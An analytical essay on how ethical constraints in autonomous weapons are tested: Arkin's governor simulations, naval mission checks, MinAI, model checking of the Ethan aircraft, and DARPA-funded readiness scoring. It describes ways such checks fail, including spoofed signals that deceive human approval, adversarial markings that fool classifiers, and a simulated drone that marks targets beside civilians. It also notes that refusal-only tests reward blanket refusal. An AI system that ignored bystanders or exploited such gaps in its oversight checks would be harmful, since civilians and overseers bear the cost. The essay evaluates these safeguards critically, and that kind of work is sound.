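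The funeral was probably the easiest of the four scenarios to simulate, because the decision depends on where the soldiers are, which a program can look up on a map. In the Apache case, the robot has to notice that a man is wounded and can no longer fight. A sentry has to tell an attacker from someone who is trying to surrender or defect, and a robot hunting a sniper has to pick one person out of a city full of civilians. These three scenarios depend on judgments about people, which the reported runs do not include.

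A simulation run is still better evidence than an argument on paper, in which Arkin could simply assume that the robot applied a rule correctly. In MissionLab, the program had to find the rule, match it to the evidence and stop the aircraft without help. The aircraft did not attack the funeral, although a mistake in the code could have made it do so.

### The convoy beside the hospital

In the second run, the aircraft identified an enemy convoy in the other kill zone. There was a regional hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The controller again proposed an attack. This time no prohibition was true at the first check, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" was true, so the governor went on to the proportionality search.

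The program selected the GBU-12 bomb and began trying release positions. It rejected one because the area of structural damage would have covered the hospital, which has its own prohibition that applies whatever the target's priority. None of the published prohibitions protects homes, so the program had to avoid damaging the apartment building only because of the limit on collateral damage. At priority 5 the program accepts "high" damage, so the same search could allow a bomb to hit the apartment building.

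The program eventually found a position from which the bomb would damage neither building, and the governor permitted the attack even though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi. The designers describe this outcome as a single potential death, but they also refer to the taxi's "occupants" in the plural. They don't state how many people were in the taxi or how many deaths count as "low", so nobody can check whether the attack stayed within the limit.

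The designers say that no release position would have avoided civilian casualties altogether, but this is probably true only of the bomb. A Hellfire has a 20-foot radius of harm to civilians, so one that hit the truck would not have harmed a taxi parked 50 feet away. The program never tested a Hellfire because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position.

The bomb's published radii make the reported result harder to understand. A GBU-12 damages buildings within 500 feet but harms civilians within 2,000 feet, and it must land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to destroy it. Suppose the hospital and the apartment building are equally far from the convoy, one due west and the other due north. The impact point that best protects both is 1,000 feet to the south-east. If the distance from the convoy to each building is *h*, the distance from the impact point to each building is

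√((*h* + 707)² + 707²)

This reaches 2,000 feet only when *h* is about 1,160 feet. If the buildings were any closer to the convoy, every usable impact point would put at least one of them inside the circle of civilian harm.

The designers describe the hospital as "in close proximity", a phrase few people would use for a building 1,160 feet away. The written account gives no distances, so the buildings may really have been that far away. If they were closer, the program must have left out the patients and residents, possibly on the assumption that people inside an undamaged building are safe. The low casualty estimate would then exclude hundreds of people who were in danger according to the group's own weapon data.

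### Two tests for protected places

The program protected the cemetery by checking whether the target was near it, and the hospital by checking whether the weapon would damage it. The prototype could have checked proximity for both, because its evidence generator can also post that a target is near a medical facility.

The choice of test may have determined both results. The table shows what would probably happen if the designers applied the same test to both places.

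| Test | Soldiers in the cemetery | Convoy near the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target close to the protected place? | Attack blocked, as reported | Attack blocked |
| Would the weapon damage the protected place? | Attack may go ahead | Attack goes ahead, as reported |

The lower left result is possible even though the soldiers were standing among the graves. By the published figures, a GBU-12 that landed 900 feet from the soldiers would kill them, but the structural damage would stop 400 feet short of them. If the cemetery was small, the program would calculate that the bomb would not damage it, so the prohibition would not apply. The program would still permit the attack only if an obligation covered musters and the harm to any civilians nearby was acceptable. The published radii are for attacks on a convoy, so the figures for a group of soldiers might differ.

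A test for structural damage can therefore protect a place without protecting the people in it. This is a serious weakness for hospitals, which the law protects mainly for the sake of their patients. A designer could fix it by rejecting any release position from which the circle of civilian harm, not just the circle of structural damage, reaches the hospital. With the published radii, this change would have ruled out the GBU-12 for many convoys near hospitals, and the program would have had to try a missile.

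The designers describe priority 2 first as "relatively low" and then as "moderate". This inconsistency did not affect the convoy run, because the program uses only the number, but it does affect what a reader can conclude from the result. A moderate priority on a scale of 1 to 5 would normally be 3. At that priority the table permits medium damage, so the program might have accepted a position that damaged some of the apartments.

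### What the two runs tested

The table covers only the two runs that the group described.

| Function or situation | Tested? | What the runs contained |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a constraint that applies | Yes | The cemetery rule matched the posted evidence |
| Suppressing an attack | Yes | The governor blocked the attack on the funeral |
| Permitting an attack under an obligation | Yes | The order to engage convoys applied |
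| Searching for a release position | Yes, with one weapon | The program rejected some positions for the GBU-12 and found another |
| Refusing because every attack would do too much harm | No | The first weapon had an acceptable position |
| Uncertain identification | No | The aircraft was confident of both targets |
| Missed or false landmarks | No | The program had correct information about the landmarks |
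| Surrender | No | Nobody surrendered |
| Deception | No | No soldier or vehicle was in disguise |
| Moving civilians | No | The taxi was stationary |
| Conflicting rules | No | The governor stopped at the cemetery rule without checking any obligation |
| Legal review of the results | No | The designers judged the results themselves |
| Comparison with people | No | No soldiers or pilots faced the same scenarios |

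The successful tests cover the main path through the program. A prohibition stopped one attack and an obligation allowed another, so the governor did not just refuse or approve everything. In the second run, the search also rejected a release position and went on to find a better one. This was a reasonable start for a prototype on a small grant, and the group did not claim that the aircraft was ready for use.

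The group reported no error rate, and two runs are far too few to estimate one. Arkin's final report to the Army states that the project met all its goals and refers to "numerous videos" of the results. It lists four videos, including one that demonstrates the governor's decisions and one that shows its operator interface. The report does not give the number of runs or mention any failures.

Repeating the same two scenarios would have added little, because a program of this kind normally gives the same answer to the same input. The designers would have had to vary the inputs. They could have lowered the certainty value for the soldiers until the governor blocked the attack because certainty was too low, or deleted the hospital from the map to see whether the bomb then landed on it. Such changes would have shown which facts the governor's decisions depended on and how large an error in those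 facts could be before it led to deaths.

A moving taxi would have been a particularly useful test. The published search estimates harm from where people are when it runs and has no step for predicting where they will be when the bomb lands, so a parked taxi was the easiest case for it. If the bomb took 20 seconds to fall, a taxi going 30 miles an hour would travel 880 feet between release and impact, and it could enter the danger area after the governor had approved the attack.

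The group simulated a wrong prediction of harm only in the separate demonstration of the guilt mechanism, not in the runs of the governor.

The 2009 simulations also left parts of the governor's algorithm untested. According to the printed steps, the program checks for surrender whenever a prohibition is true, so it should have made that check at the funeral. But nobody there had surrendered, so the run does not show whether the program would have recognised a man who had, or told friendly troops to take him prisoner. The simulations did not test whether the program would refuse an attack for causing too much harm, either. The later version of the algorithm has an explicit branch for this, but the only governor run that Arkin and colleagues describe alongside that version is the funeral, which ends before the program reaches the branch.

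The designers treated both outcomes as successes because the governor did what its constraints required. A military lawyer could have told them that the governor may well have been stricter than the law when it blocked an attack on the fighters at the funeral. The same lawyer might have objected that it was too permissive in the convoy run, because the aircraft should have tried its missiles before bombing.

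No one compared the program with people either, although Arkin's stated aim was a robot that could "perhaps act more humanely than humans do" under great stress. Pilots could have watched the same simulated scenes and decided whether to fire, perhaps under time pressure. The only human decision available for comparison is from 2006, when the American commanders also spared the funeral.

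## Other military prototypes and formal verification

Researchers elsewhere have looked for stronger guarantees than a few simulation runs can give. A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School writes a robot's orders in a form simple enough for a computer to check before launch. Two Australian researchers propose giving the weapon much less to decide. Computer scientists in Britain check every state that a decision program can reach, though their program flies a civilian aircraft.

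### Orders that a computer checks before launch

The Naval Postgraduate School in California has worked on underwater robots since the early 1990s. The first, Phoenix, used a program that reasoned in predicate logic to do the job of a submarine commander. It worked well at sea, but its builders realised that in general they could not prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they wrote each mission as a finite-state machine, a set of phases with fixed rules for moving between them. They could then follow every possible outcome and prove that the missions did what they intended. Neither robot had ethical constraints. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes how the group set out to add them with the arms manufacturer Raytheon.

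A mathematical result gives a reason to keep the missions simple. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) imagine a robot that must decide whether to release an engineer who has written the software for a railway switch. She provides the source code, but it may contain a hidden instruction that will one day send a train into a group of workers. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether that program will eventually stop. Englert and his co-authors use that result to show that no algorithm can always determine whether the hidden instruction will ever run. Their proof applies to arbitrary programs, but a mission with a fixed number of phases is limited enough for a computer to examine completely.

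In the naval design, each phase of a mission ends in success, failure or an exception, which occurs when continuing would break a constraint. An eight-phase mission without loops therefore has at most 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible sequences of outcomes. Real missions need loops, for example to keep searching an area until the robot finds something. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, allow loops only if a time limit guarantees that the mission will end.

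Staff write the orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured vocabulary that a commander can read and that software can translate into code for different robots. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues suggest in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* that staff can attach constraints such as no-fly zones, time limits and actions that need permission. Before launch, software translates the orders into an ontology, a formal description of the mission's goals, constraints and vehicles, and of how they relate. Staff can then search the ontology for contradictions and missing steps.

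### The pirate mission and what the check establishes

One of the four missions in the 2020 report sends an armed robot after a gang in small boats that is trying to capture a merchant ship. The robot has to:

1. launch and search for the ship and the pirates;
2. approach, track the boats and classify each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown;
3. warn the pirates;
4. attack if they provoke it, but only after a human commander has confirmed the classification and ordered lethal force.

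The commander controls how fast the confrontation escalates. The orders also cover what the robot does when it runs low on fuel, and the planners must consider whether a robot short of ammunition should fight to the finish or wait in reserve.

Step 4 is a weaker guarantee of human control than it looks, because Brutzman and colleagues elsewhere let supervisors authorise lethal force "either in real-time or in advance", with the approval stored in the robot's memory. Advance approval makes sense for a robot that may lose contact for hours, but it is much closer to one of Arkin's obligations than to a decision about these particular boats.

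The ontology can show that the vehicles are capable of the mission's goals, that at least one way of carrying out the mission might achieve them, and that no way of carrying it out breaks a constraint. The last result relies on a property called "canIdentify", which records that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to break a particular constraint. If staff record that the robot can tell a fishing boat from a pirate boat, the check treats this as true without testing it, which weakens the result. Brutzman and colleagues stated the assumption explicitly in 2022, writing that the robot must be able to interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach.

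The ontology also does not define what counts as a breach or as success in a phase, so developers have to describe those conditions separately in text and diagrams. The check can confirm that a warning comes before the attack, but not that the pirates could hear it.

Missing entries cause another problem. If a rule requires every attack to have an approving officer and the staff forget to name one, an ordinary database check would report an error. In the ontology language, a missing fact may just be unknown, so the system can infer that an unnamed officer exists. The 2022 paper reports unexpected inferences of this general kind, and its authors were exploring another language to avoid them. The closed-world assumption has the opposite weakness, because it treats missing facts as false.

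By 2020, the researchers had demonstrated a simulated eight-phase rescue of a sailor who had fallen overboard, with people taking part interactively. They wrote that all the missions still needed demonstrations of the full method, including the ethical check. The project's website, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, offers simulation playback of several scenarios. The playback lets a commander see how a mission should go, but it does not measure how often a real robot would follow the plan at sea.

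In the report's hardest mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals, hoping that the robots guarding a nearby fleet will attack it. In the first version, the robots react directly to the signals and attack, which the report calls a war crime. In the second, the robots compare the signals with other information and need human permission to fire. They don't receive it, so they report the threat and search for the real enemy.

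This comparison is a good argument for an approval step, but the argument depends on the person who gives approval spotting the deception. If that person sees only the warship's signals and gives permission, the robots will attack the hospital ship while following orders that passed every check.

### A weapon that looks only for reasons to stop

A hospital ship normally displays large red crosses, which an approaching missile might be able to detect. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose that weapons should recognise such signs and abort the attack. They call this "minimally-just" artificial intelligence, or MinAI. People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon aborts the attack only if it detects a protected symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender that the attack's planners did not expect. It would also log what it did, so that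 investigators could review the decision.

In the notation used earlier for the governor, the rule is roughly

Fire = T AND NOT (S AND U)

T means that people have ordered an attack on this target, S means that the weapon has detected something protected, and U means that the planners did not expect it. The formula has no term for an obligation, military necessity or the number of civilians nearby. Once someone has ordered the attack, the weapon goes ahead unless it detects a condition for stopping.

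Georgia Tech's governor withholds fire by default, so it blocks the shot if smoke prevents it from identifying the target with enough certainty. If smoke hides a red cross from the MinAI weapon, however, the attack continues. Galliott and Scholz discuss an enemy who damages the weapon's sensor in self-defence and reply that a humanitarian site would not be expected to do that, but this doesn't address smoke from a burning building next door.

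MinAI's proponents prefer its shorter list of rules because a machine that interprets proportionality and rules of engagement has more opportunities to make a fatal mistake. They describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of that more ambitious kind. Their comparison is slightly unfair, because the governor, like MinAI, can only block attacks. A robot's controller proposes the targets that the governor checks, whereas people choose the targets of a MinAI weapon, and much of the safety claimed for MinAI comes from that human choice.

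The word "unexpected" lets the planners make exceptions. If they know that enemy soldiers are firing from a building marked with a red cross, they can tell the weapon to expect the symbol and attack anyway. But planners who wrongly believe that a working hospital is an enemy base could switch off the protection in the same way.

Of the two mistaken American strikes described earlier, a MinAI weapon might have aborted the one in Minab if it had carried an up-to-date list of schools. It would probably still have attacked the car in Kabul, because the car had no protected symbol.

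An enemy could also paint red crosses on its own vehicles. This would be perfidy, a war crime in some circumstances, and Galliott and Scholz suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also consider markings designed to fool the software. In one experiment, researchers added marks resembling ordinary wear to a stop sign, and an image classifier read it as a 45-mile-an-hour sign every time. Another team's software, which first located the sign in the scene, recognised the same signs correctly every time. However, the marks had been designed to fool the first kind of software, and an enemy would design marks to fool whatever software the missile carried.

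Because people have already ordered the attack, even an unreliable recogniser could help. If it detects 70 per cent of the protected sites that planners attack by mistake, it prevents 70 per cent of those attacks, provided that the planners remain as careful as before. They may not. Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, list complacency and the transfer of responsibility among MinAI's potential consequences. If *c* is the share of mistakes the weapon catches and *m* is the factor by which complacency multiplies the mistakes, the weapon reduces the number of wrongful attacks only when

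*m*(1 − *c*) < 1

With *c* at 0.7, the benefit disappears once planners make about 3.3 times as many mistakes. Nobody has measured either number for a MinAI weapon. The 2018 article describes a concept and reports no prototype tests.

### Searching every state of a program

In model checking, a computer explores every state that a model of a program can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in each one. If the property fails, the checker reports the sequence of steps that led to the failure. A model with ten true-or-false facts can have 1,024 states, and one with thirty can have more than a billion, so researchers keep their models small or leave out details that do not affect the property.

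Formal verification is well suited to finding the kind of errors in Georgia Tech's published logic. A checker given the property "the robot never engages when every available attack would cause too much civilian harm" would soon find the missing branch in the 2009 algorithm. It could also find the sequence in which an operator stops one attack and the same override signal then permits the next. The group reports simulations of the prototype but no such check.

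Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool, have done the most relevant work, on a program called Ethan that controls an unmanned civilian aircraft. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how Ethan is designed for emergencies in which the aircraft's normal plans fail. A weapon can almost always refrain from firing, but an aircraft rolling towards another one cannot just do nothing, so Ethan may break an ethical rule if every other plan would be worse.

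The group developed one scenario with advice from a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In it, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A planning program offers three routes and labels each with the rules it might break. Rules that are worse to break rank higher.

| Route | What the aircraft might damage or hit | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself (1) and the runway lights (2) | 2 |
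| Turn right | Itself (1) and a member of the airport staff (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | An aircraft with people on board (4) | 4 |

Ethan turns left. The program compares the most serious rule that each plan might break, and counts violations only if those rules are equally serious. No number of broken lights can outweigh one injured person. The program checks only whether a plan risks breaking a rule, so a slight chance of hitting someone counts as much as near certainty.

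Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The property can be put as follows:

> In every reachable state of the model, if the agent selects plan *p*, no available plan is more ethical than *p* according to the agent's policy and beliefs.

The proof doesn't establish that those beliefs are true. Suppose another member of staff is standing to the left of the runway and the planner misses him, so it labels the left turn as a risk only to the lights. Ethan turns left and hits him. The theorem still holds, because the left turn was the best choice given the information Ethan had. In the prototype, the researchers wrote a simple planner by hand for each scenario, so the proof doesn't show whether a real planner would label its routes correctly.

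The proof also doesn't establish that the policy is right. The earlier paper's code for the brake failure prints the four ranks in reverse, with damage to the aircraft itself as 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft as 1. This is probably a misprint, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But an agent that applied the paper's ordering rule to the printed ranks would continue straight towards the other aircraft. Model checking would not catch the error, because the agent would be following its policy exactly. Someone has to check the ranks separately, perhaps by running a few cases with an obvious answer.

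Nallur objects that the method assumes a single context, which the designers have foreseen, and only one plan that could apply. The claim about plans is wrong for the brake failure, where Ethan compares three. The claim about context is closer to right, because although Ethan can handle several contexts, each is a phase of flight that its designers listed in advance with its own ranking. A rule such as "do not harm people" has to be translated into something the aircraft can detect in that phase. For example, moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air but deadly on the ground.

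Sometimes researchers must change a system before they can verify it. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, worked on a governor that simulates a robot's options to predict the outcome of each. The original robot combined several scores, such as how close a person would come to danger, into a weighted sum. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, the researchers replaced this sum for the verification with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a person or a robot suffered it. The proof therefore applies to the logical version, and anyone who relies on it for the original robot has to show that the two versions make the same choices.

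A proof is also useful only if researchers have chosen the right property to prove. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), the computer scientists Dennis and Fisher ask what properties an ethical machine should have, and argue that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee a correct system. For a weapon, "never fire while a prohibition is true" is easy to state in logic, but "never cause excessive civilian harm" can't be stated until someone defines "excessive", and the checker will then test the system against that definition.

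### How the designs compare

| Design | Rules encoded | Time of check | Default | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech governor | Prohibitions, obligations and a limit on civilian harm | Each time the controller proposes to fire | Hold fire unless an obligation applies and every other test is met | Two simulation runs described in detail |
| Naval Postgraduate School missions | Goals with constraints, such as zones, time limits and permissions | Before launch, with exceptions during the mission | No lethal force without human authorisation, which may be given in advance | Published orders, logical checks and simulations |
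| MinAI | Protected symbols, protected sites and signals of surrender | After people order an attack | Attack unless the weapon detects something unexpected and protected | A concept, with no reported prototype test |
| Ethan | Ranked ethical rules for each phase of flight | Before the aircraft adopts an emergency plan | Choose the least unethical plan available | Model checking of a civilian prototype with hand-written planners |

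Nobody appears to have published results from an armed vehicle running any of these designs, including in 2025 and 2026. The strongest evidence in the table is Ethan's proof, which concerns a program that made no decisions about whether to fire.

An army could combine the designs, since they check different things. In the hospital-ship mission, the check before launch would confirm that the orders require human permission, and model checking could show that the robot's program never fires without that permission. If an officer was deceived and gave permission, a recogniser in the missile might still detect the red crosses and abort. That last check would be most valuable if it used evidence the officer did not have, such as a close view of the hull, because the electronic signals that deceived the officer would also mislead the missile.

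## What simulated scenarios can show about compliance with the laws of war

An army that combined these checks would still need to know how often its robots break the law despite them. It can't test this by flying armed aircraft over real hospitals, so much of the evidence will have to come from simulation. The conclusions it can draw from a simulation depend on which facts the designers give the robot and which the robot has to work out itself.

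### Three questions about one attack

In the 2009 simulation, the governor permitted an attack on a convoy near a hospital. Anyone who wants to call that attack lawful has to answer three questions:

1. Does the program follow its rules? It should find the constraints that apply and act on them.
2. Do the rules state the law? A lawyer might object that the aircraft should have tried its missiles before the bomb.
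3. Do the robot's beliefs match the world? The trucks have to be enemy trucks, and the robot has to know about every building nearby.

The 2009 runs can show only whether the program followed its rules. The scenarios supplied the facts, and the designers judged the results by their own constraints, so the runs could not reveal factual errors by the program or a misreading of the law by its designers.

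More runs of the same kind would not reveal a rule that the designers left out. If they forgot to protect ambulances and ran 10,000 simulations with an ambulance in the convoy, the program could destroy the ambulance every time, and the log would record each run as a success because runs are scored against the rules the designers encoded.

Suppose that the program always follows its rules, that the rules give the lawful answer in 99 of 100 situations, and that the robot's information is correct in 95 of 100. If these errors are independent and never cancel out, the robot acts lawfully in about 94 of 100 situations (0.99 × 0.95). The same program would score 100 out of 100 in a simulation where it is given the correct facts and graded against its own rules.

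Each question therefore needs its own evidence. Simulation can show that a program follows its rules in the cases it runs, and model checking can cover every case in a model. Lawyers who did not write the rules should review a sample of the decisions to check whether the rules state the law. The robot's beliefs about its surroundings are the hardest to test. A simulator can draw realistic images for the robot's own software to interpret, but this shows only how well the software interprets simulated images. Engineers would have to stage some of the same scenes with real vehicles, smoke and actors, and check that the error rates match those in the simulator.

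### How many runs would be enough

Suppose a robot breaks the law on a fraction *p* of its missions. The chance that it completes *n* independent missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the solution is close to 3/*n*. To support a claim that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 missions, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

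| Runs, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one run fails, the testers need about 4,700 runs to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000. If they fix the fault, they must start counting again, because the corrected program is a different program.

Two runs without a failure are thus compatible with a robot that fails three times in four. The formula doesn't even apply to the 2009 simulations, because it assumes that testers draw missions at random from those the robot will fly, and Arkin's group chose the funeral and the convoy to demonstrate the design. Hand-picked runs put no limit on the failure rate, since someone could pick 3,000 scenes that the program handles well and learn nothing about the rest.

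The runs also have to be independent, which is a problem for tests that produce many variants of a few scenes. Suppose testers write 30 scenes and generate 100 variants of each by changing the weather and moving the vehicles. If the program has no rule about ambulances, it will fail in nearly all the variants of the ambulance scene and in none of the others. Survey statisticians have a formula for results that cluster in this way:

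Effective number of runs = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

*N* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of variants of each scene, and *r* is the correlation between results within a scene. If *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 59 independent runs. That is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, but not that it is below 0.1 per cent.

Random missions may include few dangerous situations. If a target stands near a hospital on 1 mission in 50, then 3,000 random missions include only about 60 with a hospital. Even if none of those 60 produces a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate near hospitals is still nearly 5 per cent. Testers can deliberately run many more hospital missions and correct for the excess when they calculate the overall rate.

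Running enough simulations is probably the easiest part, because computers are cheap. Predicting which missions the next war will contain is much harder. Someone also has to decide whether each simulated attack was lawful, and if two competent lawyers disagree about 1 attack in 20, no number of runs will support a claimed violation rate of 1 in 1,000.

### DARPA's attempt to score readiness

Newer test programmes try to add the variety that the 2009 runs lacked. The best known is DARPA's *ASIMOV* (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which aims to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out. In its solicitation, DARPA invited bidders to break ethical values down systematically, devise ways to evaluate and quantify them, and build a prototype evaluation system.

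DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach. One team comes from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months. It should therefore end around the end of 2026. Keller likens the programme's scores to technology readiness levels, a 1970s scale that engineers still use to rate how close an invention is to practical use.

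Arkin returned to the subject in a paper on reliably ethical weapons, written with Alan Wagner of Penn State and two Lockheed Martin engineers, Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman. The paper is undated, but it cites a May 2024 meeting and its contract number suggests the US fiscal year 2025, so they probably wrote it in late 2024 or afterwards.

Arkin and colleagues reuse the 2009 convoy scene and treat it as one instance of a general mission. A scenario generator produces many variants, which they call realisations. They don't list the variants, so it is unclear whether the taxi moves in any of them.

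Three quantities determine the weapon's score:

- **Ethical difficulty** belongs to the mission. Testers work it out before the simulation starts.
- **Ethical capability** belongs to the weapon. Testers estimate it, also in advance, from the weapon's capabilities, its design and the records of earlier tests.
- **Ethical activity** is what the weapon does in the simulation, and it can differ from one variant to the next.

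The team has not published the function that combines them. The weight given to capability matters because, if it is too high, excellent design documents could make up for a weapon's bad behaviour in the simulation.

An "ethics knowledge graph" connects the simulation to the score. It starts from the claim that the weapon acts ethically, which nobody can prove directly. The team divides that claim into five, one for each of the Defense Department's principles for artificial intelligence (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), and keeps dividing until it reaches claims that data from the simulation can support. The "governable" claim, for instance, might be divided until one part is that the aircraft breaks off an attack when the operator presses stop, which the simulator can record.

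This is an orderly way to find missing evidence for claims that somebody has written down, but it helps less with claims that nobody thought of. If no branch of the graph concerns ambulances, a weapon that destroys them can still score well. The graph can therefore be incomplete in the same way as the governor's list of constraints.

The result is an autonomy readiness level for each of the five principles. Level 1 is the legal minimum, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements, though the team doesn't specify what has to improve. An attack can't be 20 per cent more lawful, so perhaps they mean fewer expected civilian deaths. Letters record extra abilities, such as A for double intention and B for honour. C stands for assurance about *jus ad bellum*, the law on whether to go to war, which is a strange requirement for a drone. The team probably meant *jus post bellum*, justice after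 a war, since they discuss that earlier in the paper under the heading of hearts and minds.

They report no scores for any weapon, and they label the example graph as still under development.

### A drone that identified bystanders and ignored them

In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) report results from a similar framework, which they used to score a simulated four-rotor drone that searched for military equipment such as a mobile radar. They don't name ASIMOV, but DARPA paid for the research, and they use the same five principles and the term "autonomy readiness level", so the work is probably part of the programme.

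The team divided the five principles into 43 attributes, then into 121 behaviours, and finally into 135 things that a simulator can record. A language model turns a written description of a scene into settings for the simulator. Other software generates up to tens of thousands of variants of those settings, and the simulator renders each one in realistic detail.

The experiment used 215 configurations, which varied the drone's direction of approach, the degree of concealment, the number of civilians present and how close they were. The listed values allow only 72 combinations (4 × 2 × 3 × 3), so something else must also have varied.

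The drone did well at detecting objects and at distinguishing civilian people and vehicles from enemy ones, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it did badly at refraining from marking targets close to civilians, even in the easy configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

The reason may be that the drone's rules left out the people standing next to the target. The drone went ahead once it had enough confidence in a detection, several views from different angles, and consistent labels from frame to frame. None of these reported conditions concerns bystanders. If the list is complete, the drone followed its rules and its information was mostly correct. An engineer who read the rules could have predicted the problem without a simulator. The test is still valuable because a buyer may not be allowed to read the rules, and because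 the high score for mission success would otherwise have made the drone look ready.

The framework can also help testers distinguish bad rules from bad perception. They can replace the drone's image recognition with perfect or deliberately degraded information and run the same scene again. If the drone attacks a school bus when it relies on its camera but not when it has perfect information, the fault is in its perception. If it attacks the bus both times, the fault is in the rules or the program. The 2009 simulations in effect ran the perfect-information half of this test.

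The way REBAR calculates scores is less convincing. Each recorded item has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and a drone that passes earns that difficulty as its score. When several items contribute to one attribute, the attribute gets the lowest score among the items the drone *passed*. A separate "confidence" figure gives the share it passed. Diller and colleagues work through an example with items of difficulty 30, 50 and 80:

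| | Score in run 1 | Score in run 2 | Average score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone passes everything | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| The drone fails the easiest item in run 2 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 83% |

The second row comes from Diller and colleagues, and the first follows from the same formula. Failing the easiest item raises the readiness score by a third. They report confidence alongside the score so that failures remain visible, but a commander who compares two drones by readiness level alone would choose the one that failed, even if the failed item was "do not mark a target beside a child".

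A test's difficulty depends on its easiest factor. In the team's example for spotting vehicles, the factors are the time of day, rain, fog and altitude. A test eight hours from noon, in dense fog and from 6,000 metres, has a difficulty of only 10 if it isn't raining. The team reasons cautiously that success can certify a drone only up to the least demanding part of the test. But a drone tested for dry desert conditions could never score above 10 unless someone changed the table, which the framework allows. The factors also measure how hard it is to see, and the hardest legal cases may occur in perfect visibility.

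Even a perfect record in this experiment would have supported only a modest claim. If each of the 215 configurations had run once without a failure, and the runs had been independent and representative, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.4 per cent. The configurations fall into 12 levels of difficulty, with about 18 at each level, so the bound for any one level would be 15 per cent.

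The two teams' readiness levels have almost the same name but are not comparable. On the Lockheed Martin team's scale, a 1 means that a weapon meets the legal minimum, while a 1 out of 100 in REBAR would mean that it had passed almost nothing difficult. Technology readiness levels became useful because everyone used the same scale. Diller and colleagues also list things that no simulation can score, including whether the hardware switch that shuts down the drone works reliably. The governor's stop button also needs testing outside simulation.

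A third approach would have the weapon set its own weights. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a digital copy of a weapon runs through generated situations under two scenarios. It suggests that an autonomous system could simulate different levels of proportionality and of protection for its own side's forces, derive the weights automatically, and then decide whether to fire. People fill in the governor's table of permitted harm, so a lawyer can read it and object. Weights that change with each situation would be much harder to review beforehand.

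### Tests that supply the facts in words

Researchers have also begun to test language models on military law, usually by stating the facts in a prompt. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found only one or so published papers that explicitly evaluated such models against the laws of war. In that earlier work, Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted how often the models refused.

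If a test only counts refusals, a model that refuses every order gets a perfect score, and so does a governor that never permits a shot. A useful test must also include lawful orders and report how many of them the program refused.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions drawn from military doctrine. Its developers warn that it doesn't cover sensor uncertainty, enemy deception or broken communications, and that a high score doesn't show readiness for autonomous use. But they still recommend it for screening models in defence purchasing. That is reasonable if officials use it only to reject models that fail. Treating a pass as approval would ignore the developers' warning about high scores.

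### What the Pentagon requires before it fields a weapon

None of these scores is a legal requirement. American policy on testing autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated in January 2023. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, notes in his annotated copy that the 2023 update left that phrase unchanged.

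The directive also requires rigorous verification and validation, followed by realistic testing. Verification checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and so whether the program follows its rules. Validation checks that the specification suits the job. Realistic operational tests can reveal when the system's information about the world is wrong, and a separate legal review covers whether the weapon is lawful. On paper, the directive therefore addresses all three questions.

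The Department of Defense text sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of test runs, so officials decide case by case how much evidence is enough. Its section on testing requires engineers to retest a system after changes. This could be expensive for a weapon that uses machine learning, because each update to the perception software produces a new system with no test record. If a test took 3,000 runs, an army that updated the software every month would have to complete 3,000 runs every month.

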